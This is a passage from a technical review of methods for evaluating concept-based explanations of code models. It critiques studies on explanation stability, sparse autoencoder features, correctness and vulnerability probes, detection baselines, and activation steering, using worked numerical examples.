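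How the index counts tokens may add to the problem. If an edit renames `count` and `limit` to `v1` and `v2`, the old cluster {`count`, `limit`} and the new cluster {`v1`, `v2`} share no tokens, even though they contain the same variables. Researchers can avoid this by restoring the original names before comparing clusters, but Sharma and colleagues don't say whether they did. Inserted statements add new tokens, which lower the overlap of any cluster they join even if every original token stays in its cluster. This may partly explain why the two insertions have some of the highest values.

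Sharma and colleagues also claim that token-level methods, unlike their clusters, often fluctuate under such edits, but they didn't measure any token-level method under these eleven edits. The comparison could be tested fairly easily by finding the highest-scoring tokens before and after each edit, translating any changed names back, and computing the same overlap.

The result might not favour CoCoA as clearly as expected, because CoCoA uses Integrated Gradients to choose which tokens to explain. If an edit shifts the highest score from `<` to `count`, the concept-level explanation will probably change too, even if the clusters are stable. But if the highest score moves from `<` to `>` and both belong to the same cluster, CoCoA's explanation stays the same while the token-level one changes. Grouping tokens can therefore hide some instability in the scores. How often this happens would have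 to be measured, and the index doesn't cover it.

In practice, a user would keep the same clusters for every edited program and use the classifier to assign the program's tokens to them. A more relevant test would do the same and count how often a program's final explanation changes after an edit.

Finally, it isn't certain that all eleven edits preserve meaning. Consider two statements in C:

```
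use(buf);
free(buf);
```

Code that uses memory and then releases it is safe, but swapping those two statements creates a serious vulnerability because the program then uses memory it has already released. Reordering is only safe for statements that don't depend on each other, and Sharma and colleagues, who call this edit "statement order randomization", don't describe a check for that. Reordering produced the highest index in the table, and some of that change might be a proper response to a different program. Negating a condition preserves meaning only if the edit also swaps the two branches. Otherwise it reverses what the program does, and a low index would be a bad sign.

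### When the model itself is unstable

An explanation can also rightly change because the model's answer has changed. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked several language models what a short Python function, which collects numbers in a set called `arr`, would return for a given input. SemCoder, a model trained to reason about how programs run, answered correctly on its first attempt and described the steps correctly. When the researchers renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, it got the answer wrong. Faithful explanations of these two answers would have to differ, even though the two programs do the same thing.

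They ran this kind of test on nine models with two collections of Python programs and five kinds of edit. Most were small, open models, but two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, were closed models from late 2025. For each of four models, the table gives the percentage of the 479 programs in one collection, LiveCodeBench, whose output the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Original | Variables renamed | Comparisons mirrored | `for` loops turned into `while` loops | Loops partly unrolled |
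|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with drops of up to 70 percentage points. But the loop-unrolling results in the last column look suspicious, because each of the nine models kept between 24% and 33% of its original score, whether it started at 33% or at 100%. It would be strange for such different models to be almost equally sensitive to this edit. A simpler explanation is that only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the tool could unroll, and that the rest counted as failures. The researchers don't say how they treated programs to which an edit didn't apply, and the Auto-SPT figures show how common such programs can be.

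Some scores may also be too high. The researchers made up to two edited versions of each program but counted each program only once, so a model may have had two chances to get a program right. That could be why renaming seemed to help most of the models.

These objections don't explain all of the instability. GPT-5.2 was right about 98.5% of the programs after renaming, so nearly all of them must have had a renamed version. Missing versions therefore can't explain why Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 100% to 68.1%, although the time limit of five minutes per program might explain some of the drop.

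After renaming, SemCoder was right on 62.4% of the programs, including 23.6% that it had originally gotten wrong. It was therefore right both times on 38.8%, and must have gotten about 9% right only before renaming. In total, its correctness changed on about a third of the programs, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.2. Randomness in how the models generate text could have caused some of these changes, and repeating the unedited prompts would show how many.

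Researchers measuring the stability of explanations should record the model's answer for each version of the program. If the answer stays the same and the explanation changes, the explanation method is the most likely cause. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't, the explanation has left out whatever made the difference. Recording the model's probabilities would also help, because a detector whose probability falls from 51% to 49% gives a different answer even though its output has barely changed.

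A model can give the same answer before and after an edit for different reasons. A detector could flag a function because of a variable called `unsafe_buf`, then flag it because of its length after someone renames the variable. Two different explanations would then both be faithful. A low rate of unexplained changes is therefore good evidence for a method, but a high rate could be due to either the method or the model.

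### Features that miss part of their concept

Sparse autoencoder features have a similar problem. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. This method misses texts that should activate the feature but don't. A feature labelled "freed pointer" might activate on some freed pointers but not others, so its absence from an explanation would be weak evidence that the program has no freed pointer.

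Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked a language model to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. They did not use a label for the feature, because a bad label could lead the model to write unsuitable texts and make a good feature look insensitive.

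They examined an autoencoder with about a million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the similar texts, and 23 (about 2%) to no more than a fifth. A feature with a clear label will therefore usually respond to similar text, but a user can't tell from the label which features are exceptions.

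The failures seem to come from the features rather than from the generated texts being poor imitations. People compared these texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from texts that did activate it, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't activate on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature does. In code, a "comparison" feature might similarly fail to activate on `ptr != NULL` because a "null check" feature activates instead. If the comparison feature stopped activating after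 a small edit, a reader could wrongly conclude that the model no longer detected a comparison.

These averages probably make the autoencoders look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the text was shortened, which removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoder. They also worked with general text rather than code. In code, a concept often depends on something many lines earlier, so an excerpt of about 20 tokens, the length they used, might easily show the use of a pointer without the call that freed it.

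Code would allow a stricter version of their test, which asks a language model for similar text. Researchers could instead take a program that activates a feature, edit the program without changing its meaning, and check whether the feature still activates. But a feature that activates on every program would get a perfect score on either version, so a good score is only meaningful if the feature is also inactive when the concept is absent.

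### Edits that change the meaning slightly

The obvious complement is to make a small edit that does change the program's behaviour. In the next example, `buf` has room for n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
if (i < n)  buf[i] = x;    original
if (n > i)  buf[i] = x;    same meaning
if (i > n)  buf[i] = x;    different meaning
if (i <= n) buf[i] = x;    different meaning
```

For a non-negative `i`, the first two lines never write outside the array. The third writes only outside it, and the fourth writes one position past the end when `i` equals `n`. The second and third lines contain the same tokens in a different order, so a method that reacts only to new tokens can't distinguish the dangerous line from the safe one.

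If the less-than sign belongs to a cluster of comparison operators, the explanation "comparison operator" could apply to all four lines. It would be correct and stable, but it wouldn't help a reviewer find the flaw. To help with that, the explanation needs a concept such as "the index stays within the array", which depends on the operator, the order of the operands and the size of `buf`.

In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) proposed testing models themselves on counterfactual versions of programs to see how well they understand program logic. The vulnerability detectors that Das and colleagues tested often kept flagging functions after an edit had removed the flaw, so such detectors would probably also do badly on edits like those above.

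If a detector's output doesn't change after such an edit, a faithful explanation shouldn't change much either. A reviewer might mistake the unchanged explanation for a defect in the explanation method, when it correctly reflects a defect in the detector. Edits to the program can therefore test faithfulness only when combined with a record of how each edit affected the model's output.

### A two-sided test

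A test that uses both kinds of edit could work as follows.

1. Choose functions that played no part in building the explanations, and that have unit tests. Keep the model, the clusters, the labels and the comparison examples behind any concept direction fixed throughout.
2. Give each function one edit that preserves its meaning and one that changes it, and make the two edits as similar in size as possible. `n > i` and `i > n` are a good pair. The first version should pass all the tests, and the second should fail at least one, which proves that its behaviour has changed.
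3. Record the model's answer, its probability and the explanation for the original and both edited versions.
4. Explain the original again with a different random seed to see how much the explanation changes by chance.
5. Count how often the explanation changed, separately for cases in which the model's answer changed and cases in which it didn't.

Suppose that a team tries this on 200 functions and gets the following (invented) results:

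| Edit | Model's answer | Cases | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Same | 170 | 17 (10%) |
| Same meaning | Different | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Different meaning | Same | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| Different meaning | Different | 60 | 42 (70%) |

The explanations follow the detector's answers quite well, changing in 70% of the cases in which the detector switched its answer and in only 10% of those in which it didn't. They seem barely sensitive to the program's meaning, since they changed in 38 of 200 cases (19%) when an edit kept the meaning and in 56 of 200 (28%) when it didn't. The problem is that the detector itself responds poorly to changes in meaning, so the team should replace it and could reasonably keep the explanation method.

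A method that always gives the same explanation would score 0% in all four rows, and one that picks explanations at random would have similar rates in all four. Stability measures such as the CSI penalise only the random method.

The test edits should include some kinds that the model wasn't trained on. Hooda and colleagues found that training a clone detector on edited programs helped mainly against edits of the same kind. A model trained to ignore renaming may give very stable answers and explanations when tested only on renaming, but fail when somebody restructures a loop.

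Useless explanations that only restate the verdict ("unsafe memory use" whenever the detector flags a function, "safe memory use" otherwise) would still pass, because they change exactly when the answer does. To catch them, the team would have to read the explanations that changed and check whether they concern the part of the program that the edit affected. It should also withhold the verdict from any language model that writes the explanations.

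## Prediction tests on unseen code: correctness and vulnerabilities

Researchers test whether a concept predicts faults by scoring programs that weren't used to choose it and checking how many of the faulty ones score highly. This test is needed because a concept can have a fitting name, and a score that no harmless edit changes, but still carry no information about whether a program is faulty. A concept can do well on the test even if the model doesn't use it. Such a concept is good enough for a reviewer who only wants a warning, unless a much simpler method would work equally well.

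### How high is a high score?

Tahimic and Cheng tested whether a single sparse autoencoder feature could predict that Gemma 2 was about to write a wrong solution to a Python problem. The feature flagged 98.5% of the wrong solutions (its recall), and 70.3% of its flags were right (its precision). The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tahimic and Cheng report an F1 of 0.821 and conclude that the feature is reliable enough to serve as an alarm for developers.

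The simplest possible alarm flags every solution without looking at it. Its recall is 1 and its precision is b, the share of solutions that are wrong, so

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

Gemma 2 solved 29.9% of the problems, so b is about 0.70 and flagging everything scores 0.824, slightly more than the feature did.

Out of every 1,000 solutions, about 701 are wrong and 299 are right. Given the reported recall and precision, the feature flags roughly 690 of the wrong ones (98.5%) and 292 of the right ones (97.6%). A developer who relied on it could skip reviewing only about 18 solutions, and more than half of those would be wrong.

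A different measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on b. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The feature's AUROC was about 0.6, which means it carries a little information about errors. But the alarm flags so many solutions that most of this information is lost, so it is wrong to call the detector reliable.

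Tahimic and Cheng also found a feature for correct code, with an AUROC of again about 0.6. Its F1 was only 0.504, but that beats the 0.460 from calling every solution correct, whereas the feature for incorrect code didn't beat its own baseline. The F1 for correct code is lower mostly because the model fails more often than it succeeds. Tahimic and Cheng instead infer that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness.

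The same is true of Tahimic and Cheng's finding that error detection improves at high temperature, which makes the model choose its tokens more randomly. F1 rose from 0.821 to as much as 0.986. But they read the feature at the end of the prompt, before the model has chosen any tokens, so temperature can't affect it. With the same threshold, the feature flags the same problems at every temperature, and only the number of wrong solutions changes. Flagging every solution would give an F1 of 0.986 if about 97% of them were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng don't report the actual share.

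Melo, Mamede and colleagues got higher scores by combining many features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025). They ran pairs of buggy and repaired Java functions through GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B and selected the features whose values differed most within pairs. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify functions from those features. Half of the functions were buggy, so flagging every function as buggy would score 0.667. The table compares the best reported scores with this baseline.

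| What the alarm looks for | Share of cases | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Python, Gemma 2 | 70.1% | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Wrong Python, Gemma 2 after instruction-tuning | 61.6% | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Correct Python, Gemma 2 | 29.9% | 0.460 | 0.504 |
| Buggy Java, GitBug-Java | 50% | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| Buggy Java, Defects4J | 50% | 0.667 | 0.76 |
| Buggy Java, HumanEval | 50% | 0.667 | 0.67 |

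The Java result for HumanEval is no better than flagging everything. The GitBug-Java score of 0.89 is much better, but that dataset contains only 90 bugs, so a fifth of the data is 18 pairs, or 36 functions. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer of both models and various numbers of features, but describe no separate data for choosing among these. If they chose the best combination by its test score, 0.89 is too optimistic.

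Melo and colleagues' sparse autoencoder features beat several fine-tuned models, including GraphCodeBERT, but 144 functions from GitBug-Java is very little data for fine-tuning. A random forest trained on the original activations would be a more informative baseline, since sparse autoencoder features often do no better than the original activations when the concept is known in advance. Melo and colleagues also warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, such as token frequency.

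### Predicting failure before and after the code exists

A classifier that uses the whole activation can predict a model's failures much better than Tahimic and Cheng's single feature did. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token and tested it on 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt would be correct.

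Longer prompts often describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842, so it must also use something else. This could still be another sign of the task's difficulty, such as its topic. The single feature scored about 0.6, below even this prompt-length baseline, although the models and problems differ.

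A developer can use a score computed before generation to spot tasks that are probably too hard for the model. But the score is the same for every solution to a given prompt, so it can't help choose between them. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, instead compared activations for finished programs and found a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same task. In four models, this direction ranked solutions better than either the probability the model gave to its own code or the model's stated confidence.

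*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes how much these results vary. In the original study, the best accuracy at picking the correct program ranged from 41% to 63% across models and benchmarks. If one of four candidates is correct, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 576 configurations, varying the prompt, the tokens from which they read the activations, the data and the way they computed the direction. No configuration was best everywhere, and the best prompt for one benchmark was not the best for the other.

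The researchers suspected that incidental differences between programs were affecting the direction. In one example, the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions of a list. The model's wrong solution is a loop that steps through the odd positions, while the correct one is a single-line expression with different variable names. They therefore built pairs of programs that differ only in the fault, by making small changes such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`.

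This didn't help. For one benchmark, the new direction separated the artificial pairs very accurately but didn't transfer to ranking real candidate solutions. One explanation is that an operator that looks out of place and a solution that misunderstands the task are different concepts, even though both are labeled "incorrect" when they fail a test suite. Anyone who uses a direction named "correctness" would have to know which kinds of error were used to derive it.

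### Comparing a function with its own repair

A method that recognises one type of security flaw may also fail on another. To test this, Wiryadi trained linear probes on Python functions with four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. He then tested them on 234 real vulnerabilities of other types. He also set aside test data from the same source as the training data, with no project appearing in both, so that a probe could not score well on it by recognising a project's style.

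The cleanest comparison covers the 147 vulnerabilities that developers fixed by changing a single function. Across five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in 61–67% of cases. Chance is 50%, and the lowest 95% confidence interval starts at 52.7%, so the effect is probably real, though modest.

Asking the same models for a verdict worked less well. They wrote the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Wiryadi therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no", which rarely tie. The probes did better than this comparison for every model and prompt, but when the models reasoned step by step before answering, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

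The comparison with prompting also gives the probes an advantage, because only they learned from labelled pairs. When asked without examples, DeepSeek-Coder preferred the vulnerable function in 33.6% of cases. Reversing its answers would have made about 66% of them correct, compared with 61% for its probe. One possible reason for the low score is that fixes often add security-related code, which the model may associate with danger.

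If fixes usually add code, an even simpler rule may be to call the shorter function vulnerable. Wiryadi reports no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 61–67% reflects security.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures for C in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. In 87–88% of unseen pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along their concept direction for vulnerability. Their split was less demanding than Wiryadi's, because it kept each pair together but pairs from the same project may have been divided between the training and test sets. But when they used a linear classifier to label functions one at a time, the AUROC was at most 0.648.

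These results are compatible, as three invented pairs show:

| Function | Score when vulnerable | Score when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Logger | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Timer | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all three pairs, so the paired accuracy is 100%. But no threshold separates the two columns, because the scores vary mostly with the function's purpose. If we compare every vulnerable function with every fixed one, the vulnerable one scores higher in six of nine cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

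A reviewer looking for an unknown flaw has only one version of the code, and so only one column of this table. When a developer submits a change, both versions are available, so a paired score could in principle flag changes that make a function riskier. But ordinary changes aren't repairs, and if the direction partly represents the extra code in a typical fix, any change that adds code could score well, including one that introduces a flaw.

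Melo and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish types of weakness, using only vulnerable functions. The median AUROC was 0.877, so the type of a flaw is much easier to decode from the activations than its presence. In an explanation, a phrase such as "buffer overflow" may therefore fit a function because the function handles buffers, even if it handles them safely.

### Training a model on named concepts

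Another option is to teach a detector the concepts directly. Rahman, Tong and Le (2026), in *ConceptCoder*, chose seven that matter for common memory errors: assigning a null pointer, checking for one, following a pointer, allocating memory, accessing a buffer, checking bounds and freeing memory. A static analyser labels each statement with the concepts it contains. The model then learns to predict these labels along with the verdict, by minimising

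L = λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_verdict

The two terms are the detector's errors on the concepts and on the verdict, weighted by the λs. In the version that worked best for vulnerabilities, the verdict is based on the predicted concepts, so a reviewer could in principle see which concepts the detector found in each statement.

The researchers fine-tuned nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters, with and without concepts. As a control, they also had the models learn concepts with no obvious connection to vulnerabilities, such as loop headers, `switch` cases and assignments of constants. The table gives the average F1 scores over the nine models, recalculated from the published results.

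| Training | Four types of weakness | 134 types of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.1 | 55.1 |
| Verdict and unrelated concepts | 70.8 | 57.7 |
| Verdict and vulnerability concepts | 72.5 | 58.5 |

The vulnerability concepts raised every model's score, but the unrelated concepts provided about three quarters of the gain on both datasets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning what individual statements do, rather than from the concepts a security reviewer would care about. If a detector improves after learning to recognise calls to `free`, this is weak evidence that its verdicts depend on those calls.

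Rahman and colleagues observe that models that improved most at recognizing concepts also tended to improve most at finding vulnerabilities. Magicoder had the largest gains in both, but it also had the lowest score without concepts and so the most room to improve. Nine models are too few to tell whether better concept recognition or a low starting score explains the gains in finding vulnerabilities.

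They then edited the test programs without changing their behavior, by renaming variables and inserting dead code (code that never affects the result). The new names and function calls had appeared only in the opposite class during training, so a vulnerable function might contain names found only in safe training examples. Averaged over the nine models, F1 was 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3 with concepts. Every model did better with concepts, but these scores are far below those for unedited code, so the detectors still relied heavily on misleading names and calls.

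The gain also shrank on unfamiliar weaknesses. When models trained on the four types classified functions from the broader collection, concepts raised the average from 47.8 to 49.1. Rahman and colleagues don't give the share of vulnerable functions in either dataset, so readers can't calculate the score a model would get by flagging every function as vulnerable.

ConceptCoder's best score on the four types was 74.8, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored between 46 and 49 when prompted. This gap is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than for concepts, because models fine-tuned on the verdict alone also easily beat the two prompted models.

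### Did the detector look at the right lines?

If a detector's verdict is right, one can check whether the lines that contributed most to it include the flaw. Pintore and colleagues developed a measure of this called Detection Alignment (DA). An attribution method such as Integrated Gradients gives each line l a relevance score rₗ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value gₗ is 1 if the line is part of the flaw and 0 otherwise. Then

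DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

A DA of 1 means the flawed lines have full relevance and the others have none. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

Pintore and colleagues give the example of a function that uses `strcpy` to copy a string of any length into a buffer of limited size. The flawed line had a relevance of 0.354 and the other lines had a total relevance of 7.392, so DA was 0.354 / (1 + 7.392), or 0.042. The detector, a version of CodeBERT, gave a lot of weight to a nearby call to `memcpy`. The researchers found `memcpy` 766 times and `strcpy` 36 times in 10,018 vulnerable training examples. The detector may therefore have reached the correct classification from a learned association between `memcpy` and danger rather than from the flaw itself.

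DA was only between 0.08 and 0.12 for two detectors with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 on BigVul. Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the correct warnings. That may be true, but the low DA values are weaker evidence for it than they appear. In a 20-line function with one flawed line, an explanation might give that line the highest possible relevance, 1, and the other 19 lines an average of 0.4. DA would then be 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.4), or about 0.12, even though the explanation would lead a reviewer straight to the flaw.

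The measure needs a baseline, such as the DA of randomly shuffled relevance scores, but Pintore and colleagues report none. Their other results suggest why a baseline matters. Detectors trained on a different dataset, Devign, had a DA of 0.09 to 0.14, as high as that of the two best detectors. But their F1 scores on the same test functions were 0.10 to 0.13, and flagging every function as vulnerable would score 0.10.

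This has at least two possible explanations. The best detectors may score well because of accidental cues, which would fit the finding in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that such cues work well on BigVul. Or DA may mostly reflect how long functions are and how evenly an attribution method spreads its scores. Comparing how often the highest-scoring line is flawed with how often a randomly chosen line is flawed would help to decide between these explanations. Such a test should exclude flaws that were cut from the detector's input, because no explanation can point to them. Pintore and colleagues had to cut 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions to 510 tokens.

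### Sorting a thousand functions

All of these figures look different in a codebase where flaws are rare. Assume that a company has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, and a detector that flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 206 alarms, about 4%, are right. On a test set with 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, the same detector would raise 400 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 80% would be right. Its F1 score would be 0.80 on the test set and 0.07 in the company.

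The share of vulnerable functions varies almost as widely across published datasets. Pintore and colleagues report that 46% of the functions in Devign are vulnerable, compared with 6% in BigVul and 3% in PrimeVul. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing this share, and precision measured on balanced pairs poorly predicts how many false alarms a reviewer will face.

The detector is still useful, because the 206 functions it picked contain eight of the flaws, whereas 206 picked at random would contain about two. Whether they are worth reading depends on how long each one takes and how much damage a missed flaw would do.

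But an 80% detection rate with 20% false alarms is better than most of the evidence supports. If the scores of vulnerable and safe functions follow two bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.88. Wiryadi's probes reached 0.77 to 0.85 on the types of weakness they were trained on. The best AUROC in the C study by Melo and colleagues was 0.648. Under the same assumption, detecting 80% of the flaws at that AUROC would mean flagging about 62% of the safe functions, so the reviewer would get 8 true alarms among more than 600.

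A second check could remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 6 true alarms and 40 false ones would pass both checks, so roughly 14% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two concept scores from the same model are unlikely to be independent, though, since both could react to the same misleading cue. A static analyser or a test would be a better second check because it works differently.

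A reviewer with little time could also read the functions from highest to lowest score instead of using a threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.88 would put about three of the ten flaws in the 20 highest-scoring functions, while an AUROC of 0.648 would put fewer than one there on average. Twenty functions chosen at random would contain an average of 0.2 flaws. Researchers who want to show that a concept helps with sorting could directly report the number of flaws among the highest-scoring functions, using a collection in which flaws are as rare as they are in practice.

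## Interventions on the model: does it use the concept?

The hypothetical detector that scores functions by their length (F = a) does not use its other number, b, which records whether a function frees memory. Because b still predicts the warnings, we have to edit b and see that the score stays the same to show that the detector does not use it.

### Steering and removal

In a real model, researchers usually edit the activation x along a concept direction d, scaled to have length 1. Steering adds some of the direction:

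x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. Removal subtracts whatever x contains along d:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

If a function has a = 3 and b = 1, and d is (0, 1), removal changes the activation from (3, 1) to (3, 0), and F stays at 3. If the detector's score were a + 2b instead, the same edit would lower it from 5 to 3.

Tahimic and Cheng make the removal permanent by editing the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the activations, they compute

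W′ = W − W dᵀd

so that the model can no longer write anything along d.

Both tests need a control, because a large enough disturbance will damage almost any output. When Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma 2 towards incorrect code, they searched for the best strength and settled on α = 287, about ten times the strength they used for correct code. The model filled its programs with the digit 8, and they report that even an unrelated feature had a substantial effect at that strength. A steering experiment should therefore also test random or unrelated directions at the same strength.

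When the intervention removes a concept, the control direction should also be about as active as the concept. Tahimic and Cheng used as their control a feature that doesn't discriminate between right and wrong solutions. Such a feature could be equally active on both or never active on either, and removing one that is never active would change very little.

Some researchers set a sparse autoencoder feature to zero and then replace the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the feature's contribution and keeping the rest of the original activation. Tahimic and Cheng avoid this problem by editing the original activations and weights.

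### Steering towards correct code

Steering towards correctness repaired 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the right ones. One repaired solution was for a task that required counting how often each character occurs in a string. The model's original code returned a dictionary in which every count was zero. After steering, the model wrote a loop that counted the characters correctly.

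The net effect depends on how many solutions were right to begin with. If that share is p, steering changes it by

0.0404 × (1 − p) − 0.1466 × p

which is zero at p = 0.216. The table applies this to 1,000 programs, assuming that the two rates stay the same. Gemma 2's own share was 29.9%.

| Right before steering | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 34 | 22 | +12 |
| 29.9% | 28 | 44 | −16 |
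| 60% | 16 | 88 | −72 |
| 90% | 4 | 132 | −128 |

Steering would therefore make Gemma 2 slightly worse and a good model much worse, partly because Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength α to maximise repairs without counting breakages. A different α might have balanced the two better.

They suggest steering only when their error-predicting feature flags a program. But that feature flagged nearly all of the correct solutions along with the incorrect ones. If the flagged programs respond to steering like the others, selective steering would break more programs (about 43 in 1,000) than it would repair (about 28).

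The repairs also probably have little to do with correctness. The published rates fit small counts, with 11 repairs among 272 wrong solutions and 17 breakages among 116 right ones. Comparing with the unsteered model doesn't help, because its repair rate is 0% by definition. When Tahimic and Cheng removed the control feature, which is unrelated to correctness, 5.5% of the wrong solutions became right, compared with about 4% when they steered towards correctness, although removal and steering are different edits. Some wrong solutions may become right simply because the edit leads the model to generate a different solution.

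The same caution applies to their advice on prompts. Steering towards correctness raised the share of attention on the prompt's test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and they conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to tests. But this steering broke more programs than it repaired, so the extra attention accompanied worse results overall. Varying the tests in the prompt would check this conclusion more directly.

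### When removal leaves only comments

Removing the correctness direction had a much larger effect, breaking 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for the control. The gap is too large to be chance, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for code generation.

However, the damaged outputs were often comments or empty strings. The comments were still relevant to the task, so the model had kept some information about the problem but no longer wrote a program. This suggests that the model needs the direction to write code at all. If the direction represented correctness, removing it should produce programs that run but give wrong answers. The feature also mainly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comments, which fits a role in starting or formatting code better than a role in making it correct.

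To test whether the direction is specific to correctness, researchers could remove it while the model works on problems it normally gets wrong. If those wrong programs also turn into comments, the direction isn't specific to correctness. Researchers could also count the outputs that still contain a runnable function, and compare the share of these that are correct to the share before removal. A better control would be a direction that is active whenever the model writes code, right or wrong.

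### Edits that create a new route to the output

Even an edit with a specific effect and a good control can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a small change to the hypothetical detector can illustrate. Let its activation have a third number, c, which is 0 for every real function, and let its score be

F = a + c

The detector still doesn't use b. Suppose researchers looking for "freed memory" arrive at the direction d = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which mixes b with c. For one function, removing d changes the activation from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0.5, −0.5), and the score falls from 3 to 2.5. For a function that doesn't free memory, b and c are both 0, so removing d changes nothing.

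The edit therefore lowers the score for exactly those functions that free memory, but it does so by carrying information from b into c, a route that the unedited detector never uses. The result could easily be mistaken for excellent evidence that the detector uses the concept. Testing random directions wouldn't expose the mistake, because in a model with thousands of numbers they would contain very little of c. Researchers could expose it by noticing that c = −0.5 never occurs on real code, or by editing b alone, which leaves the score at 3.

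A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output could find this direction, but subtracting the average activations of two sets of functions wouldn't produce it, since c is 0 in both sets.

An intervention can also miss information that the model uses. If the model stores the same information in two places and either is enough, removing one copy doesn't change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a controlled edit as evidence about the effects of that edit, and ask for further tests of the route through the model before anyone describes how the unedited model works.

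### Steering with a security concept

The broadest steering experiments on code so far concern security. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues extracted a direction from pairs of secure and insecure snippets for the same task. They showed the model both snippets, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and asked it to choose. They then appended each letter in turn, recorded the activations, and averaged the difference between the secure and the insecure choice. Fifty Python pairs were enough, because adding more hardly changed the direction.

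Wendlinger and colleagues then added this direction at one layer while six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters completed code. The 91 prompts came from CodeGuard+, a benchmark in Python and C/C++ that covers 34 types of weakness. Unit tests checked whether each program worked, and two static analysers looked for flaws. Both checks are needed because a program containing only comments compiles and has no vulnerabilities. When they put a comment about security in the prompt instead of steering, StarCoder2 often wrote only comments, and just 13.7% of its programs were both working and secure.

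The table gives percentages of generated programs. "Reversed" means that the researchers subtracted the direction instead of adding it.

| Model | Working, unsteered | Working, steered | Working and secure, reversed | Working and secure, unsteered | Working and secure, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
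| Mistral | 73.2 | 76.5 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| Code Llama | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

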